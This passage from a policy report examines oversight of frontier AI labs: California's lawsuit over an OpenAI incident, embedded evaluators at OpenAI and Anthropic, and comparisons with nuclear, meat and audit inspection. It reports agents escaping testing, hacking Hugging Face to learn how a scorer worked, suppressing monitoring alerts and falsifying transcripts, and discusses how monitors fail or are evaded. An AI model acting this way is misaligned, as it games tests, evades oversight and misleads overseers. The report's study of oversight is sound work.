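Two other California proposals, introduced in 2025, address who should do the checking. SB 813, as introduced, would have allowed the Attorney General to designate private bodies to certify AI models using the bodies' own safety plans, subject to state review. As an incentive, developers that obtained a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have collected reports of misconduct by auditors. It did not set a standard for the models or companies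 they audit.

### Federal promises and inquiries

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Courts cannot enforce the accord as they could a statute, and a company can still reject its auditor's advice.

Even so, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators in November and said that this supported its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest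 reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research organisation, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after a model's initial training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers with debugging, but will also publish its findings.

These assignments involve observing, testing and reporting, and OpenAI mentions no power to give orders in describing them. Goodfire's work is the closest to operations, because debugging a model in training is ordinary engineering. Goodfire could also later have to judge a model it helped repair, a conflict of interest familiar to financial auditors.

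The federal government also tests models by agreement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation inherited agreements that its predecessor made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. These provided for access to major new models before and after release. The center can share its results with a developer and suggest fixes, but the agreements do not require its approval before release. In this respect, its tests differ from the pre-release inspections that aviation regulators perform, even when the technical work is similar.

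The Federal Trade Commission has stronger legal tools. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and can compel companies to hand over documents. In September, an official confirmed that the commission was investigating several AI developers. An inquiry alone does not change how a company trains or monitors its models, but a settlement might, because the commission has often used settlements to place companies under years of outside review. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook, for example, required independent assessments of the company's privacy programme every two years for two decades.

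Congress could replace some of this with binding law. Goyal and colleagues report that some federal bills would require audits of frontier AI companies. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a proposal in the House of Representatives, so it gives overseers no power.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the science and technology ministry but is not a regulator, and no statute requires a developer to give it a model, answer its questions or follow its advice. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, with both companies' agreement.

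Relying on agreement has practical advantages. An institute without powers to punish can ask for an early version of a model without the developer's lawyers treating each question as the start of a legal case. It can also change its tests as models change, without waiting for new legislation. But it depends on the developer's continued goodwill, and it risks losing access to the next model if it publishes a damaging result or asks for more than the company wants to share. A developer that has something serious to hide can also refuse access without breaking any law.

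The investigation at OpenAI after the July incident had similar limits. Goyal and colleagues report that the three outside researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, could not query the main model involved, and had to accept OpenAI's right to redact non-public information from their report. The company under investigation therefore helped decide which findings were possible, though this does not make the findings wrong.

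### What California asks a court to order

California has tried to obtain by lawsuit what SB 53 does not provide. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims, neither of them under SB 53. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, a doctrine for hazards that affect a whole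 community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards. The reply is relevant to whether the suit is fair, but other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's statements accurate. As of November, no court had ruled on either claim.

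California wants the court to make OpenAI stop breaking the law and develop and test its models safely, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

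The size of the penalties depends on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 cases as a single violation by both named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted every customer misled by a false assurance, as California courts have done in some other cases, the penalties could be enormous.

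The order about conduct matters more for operational interference. "Develop models safely" sounds like a required result, but it is too vague for a company or a judge to tell whether it has been followed. The court would probably have to be more specific. It could order OpenAI to keep agents under test from reaching the internet and let its engineers decide how. Or it could prescribe the method by specifying the isolation software, the number of reviewers and the alarm thresholds. A judge would be poorly placed to choose among such details and might rely on an outside expert, who would then have considerable influence over OpenAI's systems. The public nuisance claim raises a similar problem, since abatement means removing the hazard, and somebody has to decide when it is gone.

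A second lawsuit under the same Unfair Competition Law asks for much more. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the xAI business, on 12 November, and they want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that the risks will rise as the systems become more capable.

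California accepts that developers can build AI safely and says that OpenAI did not, while the nonprofits say that nobody currently knows how. If they are right, a better sandbox would not be enough and development would have to halt. Unlike the Attorney General, the nonprofits must also show that they themselves lost money or property, because the law requires this of private plaintiffs. Even if they do, a judge may hesitate to freeze an entire industry under a statute that legislators wrote for unfair business practices.

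### Where powers are missing and where they overlap

The table groups the acts on the scale, from observing to stopping, into four kinds. "None" means that the instrument itself does not grant the power, although another law might.

| Instrument | Obtain information | Test or audit, and against what | Require a change | Order a halt | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, backed by fines | Commission or its experts, against the Act | Yes, under conditions | Yes, for models on the market | Evaluation power since August 2026 |
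| EU Code of Practice | Reports to the AI Office | Evaluator whom the developer chooses; risks from the code, thresholds from the developer | None | None | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, internal-use summaries | None | None beyond legal duties | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks, incident reports | None | None beyond legal duties | None | From January 2027 |
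| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework | Annual private audit, against the statute and so largely the developer's framework | None for the auditor | None for the auditor | Audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | By consent | Outside assessment of the developer's safety controls | None | None | Voluntary |
| US and UK government testing agreements | By consent | Government testers, using their own tests | None | None | Voluntary |
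| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by legal demand | Possible under a settlement | Through an order or settlement | Not a standing power | Inquiry under way |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Subpoenas and court procedure | None yet | Sought from the court | Depends on the order | No ruling |

The largest gap concerns models still in training or used only inside the company. The EU's power to halt covers models on the market, SB 53 gives overseers summaries, and embedded evaluators have access but no authority. A court could in principle stop a training run, but first someone would have to learn of the danger, bring a case and persuade a judge. The July break-in took only days, which is too fast for a lawsuit or a structured dialogue, so in an emergency of this kind only the developer's own staff can act in time.

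Powers to obtain information are also weaker in practice than on paper. California's subpoena was compulsory, but the Attorney General says OpenAI responded with blog posts, public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Whichever account is right, a legal demand often starts a negotiation, and an evaluator working inside the company may learn more in a week than an investigator does in two months.

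Powers overlap most after an incident. California has investigated and sued over the same break-in, other states have asked questions about it, and it appears in the nonprofits' complaint, while the Federal Trade Commission is examining the industry as a whole. A company may reasonably object to answering similar questions many times for offices that cannot bind one another. Duplication can help when one overseer catches what another misses, but it can also spread mistakes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as "released", although OpenAI had not released it.

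Overlap can also make developers less willing to share information. In its case against OpenAI, California cites the company's October report that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's stock-market filing, which warns that the insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that on-site evaluators will find improprieties that create legal risks, and they recommend agreeing in advance on how to handle legally required disclosure. Such an agreement can settle who receives a subpoena and who tells the other party, but it can't guarantee that an evaluator's notes will stay out of court.

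## Access to systems and staff, and permanent presence on site

An evaluator that cannot give orders depends on the information it can gather. Charnock and colleagues describe three channels for gathering it inside a developer: using the company's systems, talking to its staff and reading its documents. They expect most assessments to need all three, so that evaluators can check what they learn from one against the others. Each channel also makes demands on the company, and some can disrupt its work even when the evaluator does not intend to change anything.

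### Systems, staff and documents

Access to systems lets evaluators test safeguards themselves. They can send staged misbehaviour through a monitor and follow it from the first record of the action to the person who should review it. Testing the whole chain can reveal faults between components. For example, a classifier may correctly judge every action it receives while the software that feeds it leaves some actions out. An evaluator who tested only the classifier would miss the omission.

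A developer could instead build a copy of its system for outside evaluators to test remotely. It would have to update the copy whenever the original changed, and the evaluators would struggle to confirm that the two matched. Testing the live system avoids these problems but can set off false alarms or interrupt real work. Engineers also have to set up and supervise the evaluators' access. An unannounced visit might even require a company to pause or alter a large training run.

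Staff know things that nobody has written down, such as which alarms reviewers have learned to ignore. Evaluators can interview them, watch them demonstrate a procedure, or sit in on the meetings where they decide how to handle an incident. One Anthropic employee told METR that making training tasks harder to cheat on had been the company's main defense against models that game their scores. A list of safeguards might not show how heavily the company relied on that one.

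Evaluators' presence can also change how employees behave. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that outsiders cannot see. That would harm the company as well as the assessment, since colleagues who need the information may not be in the new channel. Other employees may tell an evaluator about worries they have never raised with management. Managers may regard this as a leak, though it could be the most useful information the evaluator receives.

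Documents let evaluators compare a company's claims with its evidence. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A small gap in total coverage can fall where the risk is greatest, so evaluators need the list of exemptions as well as the percentage. Records can also be false. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from that incident and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

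Reading documents puts little strain on systems in operation, but lawyers and other staff may first have to remove personal data and unrelated secrets. Sharing documents also creates legal risk. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report.

Access to systems, access to staff and a permanent presence on site all expose trade secrets. Some of these secrets are in files, while others are working methods that an evaluator can learn by watching engineers. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and making them wait before they join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator bound by such rules might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to move directly to a rival. Outside evaluators can also become targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen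 one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Working on site with company devices reduces this risk because the material stays in the building.

### Parity with comparable employees

Embedded assessment is meant to give evaluators the same access as comparable employees. For questions about alignment, Charnock and colleagues take the comparable employees to be senior alignment researchers. Evaluators could ask for more access, and the developer would have to agree or give a specific reason for refusing.

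This standard should reduce disputes between the two sides, because the company has already worked out what those employees need. But evaluators will also share the employees' blind spots. An evaluator who knew only what OpenAI's leaders knew when they had the server repaired in July would also have missed what the agents' messages meant. The standard must therefore include the right to ask for more.

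Anthropic has come closest to giving outside evaluators the same access as its own staff. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to CNA, the six METR employees at Anthropic have roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architectures.

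METR is in the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. OpenAI's November contracts offer "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, according to ITPro. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised.

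More access does not always produce a better audit. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying three resources. The first was access to the model under audit. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answers, while higher levels added the numerical scores behind them and then the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation. The second was data, meaning the number of queries the auditor could make. The third was compute, which they measured by the size of the auditor's network.

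Suppose P(a, n, c) is the best audit performance that anyone achieved with access level a, n queries and compute c. As an invented example, if P(1, 1000, c) equals P(3, 200, c), then 800 extra queries make up for two levels of access. If no number of queries closes the gap, then queries can't substitute for access in that task.

The results differed by task. When the auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people, extra queries and compute helped more than access did. Access was decisive for detecting a developer that had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For spotting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit. With kinds of lie that the auditor had not met in training, more access sometimes failed to help, but more compute still helped.

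A developer that wants to protect its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. This substitution works badly when the evaluator suspects the developer of manipulating the evidence, which is when a developer might most want to limit access. The first two tasks also used small classifiers the researchers had trained, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to frontier models. All three tasks concern access to a model, which is only part of what an embedded evaluator examines.

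### Three short assessments in 2026

METR carried out three short assessments inside frontier AI developers in 2026, two of them with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may work against their developers. METR (2026) described the assessment at Anthropic, and Wijk and colleagues reported on the investigation after the Hugging Face break-in. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, covered a separate test at OpenAI.

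| Assessment | Evaluators and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitoring, published in March | One from METR, three weeks | Relevant internal systems, information and staff | Only part of the monitoring and security systems |
| OpenAI's July incident | Two from METR and one from Redwood, six days | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message board entries, nine researchers | No use of the main model, no direct access to infrastructure |
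| OpenAI's agent monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | One from METR and one from Redwood, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts, company devices, only a broad public summary |

At Anthropic, METR's David Rein attacked the monitoring as a hostile agent might and found weaknesses that the company's own checks had missed. Anthropic has since repaired some of them. METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work.

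Rein also left Anthropic examples of covert attacks and a small set of test cases, which METR expects will help the company improve its monitors. But this complicates the next assessment, because once a company has tuned its monitors on an evaluator's attacks, catching those attacks is weak evidence that the monitors will catch new ones.

The exercise had other limits. Charnock and colleagues note that the published account does not mention any test of whether flags reached reviewers in time. It also does not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had declined to fix the faults, though this question did not arise for some serious findings because Anthropic acted on them quickly.

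The investigation at OpenAI was meant to last two days. For the first two of three visits, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

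The extra visits changed their account substantially. They first thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of a large project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an individual agent. A report written after two days would have contained that mistake and probably others.

The outside researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, so the outsiders had the same access to it as employees but still lacked something they needed. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations ask whether agents would have done worse under other circumstances and, according to The Decoder, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Neither question was among the seven that OpenAI and the researchers agreed on, and the first would be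 hard to answer without running the model again.

Even the data they did have was too much for the three researchers to read, so they used AI agents to analyse it. This used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold over the three visits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. Access to a million messages is of little use without the compute to analyse them, and the researchers got both from the company under investigation.

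The investigation nevertheless suggested that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their tests worked, and much less to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way, a fault that the test set's creators estimate affects 30 to 40% of its target programs. Removing the impossible tasks might eliminate that reason to cheat, but hiding the answers better would not.

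The third assessment found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while they worked. Because they assessed only the version that existed on or before the day they arrived, their findings were partly out of date before they left.

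Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should stay on site permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and look more closely after a serious incident or a major change. A permanent team could follow a repair to completion and would not have to renegotiate access during an emergency. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a step in that direction, in which a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. If a permanent team is not yet possible, Charnock and colleagues favour regular visits, with extra visits after agreed events. A company that chooses when evaluators visit might invite them only when it expects good results.

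### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have hosted permanent inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, stations at least two resident inspectors at each. Its rules have long required the plant to give them a free office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must first pass the usual checks for identity, security and radiation safety. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

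Giving inspectors the same access as employees is thus a much older standard than the debate about AI. In practice, inspectors can enter the control room, read its logs and the plant's internal fault reports, and watch tests and repairs. They attend planning meetings and question operators about anything unusual. They also choose which equipment to examine, so the company cannot confine them to the parts that work well.

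Only licensed operators, not inspectors, may touch the controls, and the company that runs the plant remains responsible for its safety. An inspector who finds a valve in the wrong position tells the supervisor on duty, who decides what to do. If the response is inadequate, the inspector can alert the commission, which can issue an order. However, separate rules limit the new requirements the commission can place on an existing plant.

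Leaving control of a nuclear reactor to its licensed operators keeps one group in charge during an emergency. It also leaves inspectors free to criticise any decision, because they made none of them. AI developers have no licensed operators, so the boundary between inspecting and operating depends on contracts and software permissions. An engineer's account at an AI company may allow its user to edit code, change a monitor's settings or start a training run. An evaluator who receives an identical account to see what the engineer sees can also take the same actions. Contracts for embedded assessment therefore need to separate permission to view systems from permission to change or run them.

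Inspectors who work beside the same people for years may start to see the plant as its managers do, or hesitate to embarrass colleagues they like. This is a form of capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees. The commission has long guarded against it by limiting how long an inspector can stay at one plant, usually to seven years. On-site bank examiners face the same pressure.

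Rotation loses knowledge, because each new inspector has to learn the plant from the beginning. AI developers' systems change from month to month, so much of that knowledge would soon be out of date anyway, and evaluators could move on after a much shorter stay. The small number of qualified people is a harder constraint on rotation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that where rotation is impossible, people from the evaluator's own organisation who do not work at the developer should review the findings periodically.

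### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a large cavity beside it. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and had to rely on its emergency systems.

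The corrosion had probably gone on for several years while resident inspectors were stationed at the plant. Boric acid clogged the air coolers near the reactor, and fine rust clogged the filters of radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to keep replacing them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had neither recognised their importance nor fully passed the information on. The commission had also considered the company a good performer and therefore inspected it less and asked fewer questions.

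Specialists elsewhere in the commission knew that nozzles of this kind could crack, because other plants had found cracks in theirs. In late 2001, they drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year, but the commission accepted a date in mid-February. None of these specialists were at the plant, where the commission's own staff did not recognise the symptoms. The company also misled the regulator, and in 2006 it accepted responsibility for false statements that employees had made about earlier inspections of the lid.

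Being on site had given the inspectors access to the evidence, but to detect the problem they also had to interpret that evidence, pass it on and check the company's claims against the steel itself. OpenAI's staff also had evidence before the Hugging Face break-in and failed in a similar way. An evaluator on site could easily have failed too. The risk is lower if evaluators read samples of raw transcripts instead of relying on the company's summaries, and if they report to colleagues who see similar faults at several developers.

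Davis-Besse is one failure and does not prove that resident inspectors are ineffective. Faults they notice early rarely become widely known, so the accidents their presence has prevented are hard to count.

### Slaughterhouses, where work stops without an inspector

A reactor can run through the night while its resident inspectors are at home, but Charnock and colleagues note that an American slaughterhouse under federal inspection may not slaughter or dress animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. Inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards, and the plant can sell only meat that has passed.

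When a company can operate only with an inspector present, it depends on the government's ability to supply staff. An inspector's absence stops the work even if nobody has found a fault or issued an order. In 2013, budget cuts threatened to force the Department of Agriculture to furlough its inspectors for several days, and the department warned that meat plants across the country would have to halt production. Congress provided the money in time to prevent the furloughs.

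This arrangement suits slaughterhouses because inspectors make the same kind of judgement many times a day using settled criteria, and can remove one carcass without closing the plant. AI development is less regular. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began in July. An evaluator who had to be present whenever agents ran would either delay most of the company's work or start approving it without checking.

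A narrower rule might work. A developer could agree to run its most dangerous tests, such as trials of hacking ability with safeguards turned off, only while an evaluator is watching. The July tests ran around the clock for days, so even this would take several evaluators working in shifts. The rule would also give evaluators an effective veto over those tests, since a test would have to stop if they left.

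Continuous presence does not guarantee detection in slaughterhouses either. In 1993, four children died in an outbreak linked to undercooked hamburgers made from meat that had passed federal inspection. The inspectors examined carcasses by sight and touch, which cannot detect *E. coli* bacteria. An evaluator who watches agents at work without tools for analysing their actions would have a similar difficulty.

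### Seeing more without steering

The simplest safeguard against interference is read-only access, which lets evaluators examine code, settings and logs but not change them. It removes the risk that an evaluator with an employee's account will alter a monitor by accident. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already receive read-only access at the banks they visit. Heavy searches can still slow a live database, so large analyses should run on a copy.

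Evaluators need more than read-only access to test a safeguard, because they have to take actions that test it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag evaluators' traffic to filter out the alerts it causes. But if the staff who review alerts can see the tag, the test no longer measures how they respond to a real alarm. The developer could instead show the tag only to the few managers who know about the test. It would also have to keep the tag out of its AI agents' reach, or an agent could use it to disguise real misbehaviour as a test.

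Evaluators can run some tests on saved checkpoints while training continues, which shows them how the model is changing without delaying the run. In an early trial, the developer could run the evaluators' tests on its own checkpoints and send back the results. This would protect the developer's methods, but the evaluators would have to trust it to run the tests properly.

A liaison, an employee who coordinates the assessment, can protect staff from scattered requests. The liaison knows which engineer can answer a question and who is busy with an outage, but could also become a gatekeeper who sends evaluators only to reliable colleagues. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA, and a liaison could schedule these interviews without attending them.

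Evaluators could also send their suggestions to the liaison in writing. An engineer would then be less likely to change a monitor because of a passing remark, without a company decision or a record of who proposed the change.

Developers will still want to refuse some requests. If the developer and evaluator agree in advance on the grounds for refusal, such as customers' privacy or legal privilege, it is harder for the developer to invent a reason when a question becomes uncomfortable. Once the developer has given its reason, the evaluator can report how the refusal affected its conclusions.

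Information withheld on agreed grounds can still be important. Anthropic has an obvious commercial reason to withhold its models' architecture from METR, and does so. But a change in architecture could give a model more control over the reasoning that monitors read, or let it do more work without writing down its reasoning. METR might then see that a monitor had become less reliable but be unable to find out why.

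## Independence of the auditor and of the developer

A developer that decides what METR may see has some control over what METR can conclude, and can end up managing its own audit. An evaluator can also gain too much influence over the developer. If she works beside the same engineers for months and knows more than they do about how monitors fail, they may start asking her what to build, and she can end up managing part of their work. American accountants have dealt with both problems for decades.

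### What financial auditors may not do

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires companies that sell shares to the public to hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. Its independence rules bar that firm from acting as the client's management, which includes serving as a director or employee, even temporarily, and performing "any decision-making, supervisory, or ongoing monitoring function". Investors rely on the auditor to check what managers tell them. If the auditor made some of the managers' decisions, nobody independent would check those decisions, and managers could blame the auditor when one went wrong.

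The rules also stop auditors from auditing their own work. An audit firm may not keep a client's books, design the client's accounting software, value its assets or run its internal audit. People who have made a mistake tend to miss it later for the same reason they made it. If they spot it, they must choose between reporting it and protecting their reputation.

Congress wrote rules on auditor independence into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after an accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. An audit firm in that position could lose far more than its audit fee if it challenges the client.

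Other parts of the act protect the auditor from the client's managers. A committee of directors who are not part of management hires the audit firm, sets its fee and oversees its work. Executives may not mislead or pressure the firm. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years, and members of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. But the company under audit still pays the auditor, a conflict of interest that financial auditing has never resolved.

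### An evaluator who repairs a monitor

Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitor does not read the commands that agents send through one tool. She reports the flaw. The engineers are busy and ask for help, so she writes a filter that covers the tool and sets its alarm threshold. A year later, the developer hires her organisation to certify its monitoring.

The auditor decided how many false alarms the reviewers should accept in order to catch more real misbehaviour when she picked the filter's threshold score. A manager should have made that choice. When she tests the filter, she will probably try the attacks she had in mind when she wrote it, and the filter will probably pass. If it fails in use, the developer can point out that the auditor's organisation both designed and certified it.

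Banning evaluators from helping developers fix the weaknesses they find would waste scarce knowledge. Financial auditors may describe a weakness in a client's controls and suggest improvements, as long as the client's managers choose and design the repair. An AI evaluator could likewise hand over the commands that got past a monitor, state what a repaired monitor should catch, and criticise the engineers' design before they build it. Another organisation could then certify the result, using attacks that the developer has not seen.

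Only a handful of organisations can attack an AI monitor competently, so a strict independence rule might leave nobody free to certify anything. A second team from the organisation that helped repair the monitor would be a weaker substitute for a separate organisation, and its report should disclose what its colleagues contributed to the repair.

The SEC's ban on "ongoing monitoring" by auditors points to a risk for evaluators who stay on site permanently. An evaluator who reads the monitor's flags every day will sometimes notice a dangerous one before the company's reviewers do. If the reviewers come to expect this, they may read fewer flags themselves, and the evaluator becomes part of the safeguard she is there to assess. A developer can guard against this by asking whether the safeguard would work as well without the evaluators.

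### OpenAI's four contracts

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company offered each of them different terms.

| Assessor | Time and staff | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Agreed models and periods, training data, checkpoints, employees whom OpenAI authorises | Two reports, after redactions |
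| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | A team on site for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety documents | One report, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

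Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

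Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted report. The committee's role somewhat resembles that of a corporate audit committee, except that an audit committee also hires the financial auditor and sees the terms before anyone signs them.

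The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests missed dangerous behaviour in an internal-only model, it would report this to the committee but could not publish it.

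Apollo's contract bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement by Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

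Financial auditors also ask managers for written confirmation, but they demand it as evidence. If managers refuse, the auditors generally cannot give the accounts a clean opinion, which a listed company needs to keep selling its securities. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI's confirmation is a permission that Apollo needs. A refusal leaves a gap in Apollo's report and perhaps embarrasses OpenAI, but does not block any sales.

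OpenAI selected the training run, and METR can set its own priorities within it. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

Goodfire's assignment resembles consulting more than auditing, and Mowshowitz likens it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work can help OpenAI's engineers without being an independent check.

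### How the contracts compare with the September pledge

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. The clearest evidence that the contracts fall short is a statement by Transluce, one of the assessors, that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. But Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

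EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale also warned that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. That depends on what Apollo finds. One of the four claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. A single well-documented attempt would refute the claim, even if Apollo saw only a small part of the record. But if Apollo finds no attempt in the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to show it, it can't rule one out elsewhere.

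OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

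The lack of standards explains why the terms vary, and a company has good reason to be cautious at first with people it has not worked with before. These explanations are less convincing for METR, which had already worked on site at OpenAI twice that summer. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards in October and still gave METR roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Some critics of OpenAI also have reasons to be hostile; Mother Jones, for example, discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the published terms can be compared with Altman's promise regardless of anyone's motives.

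### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

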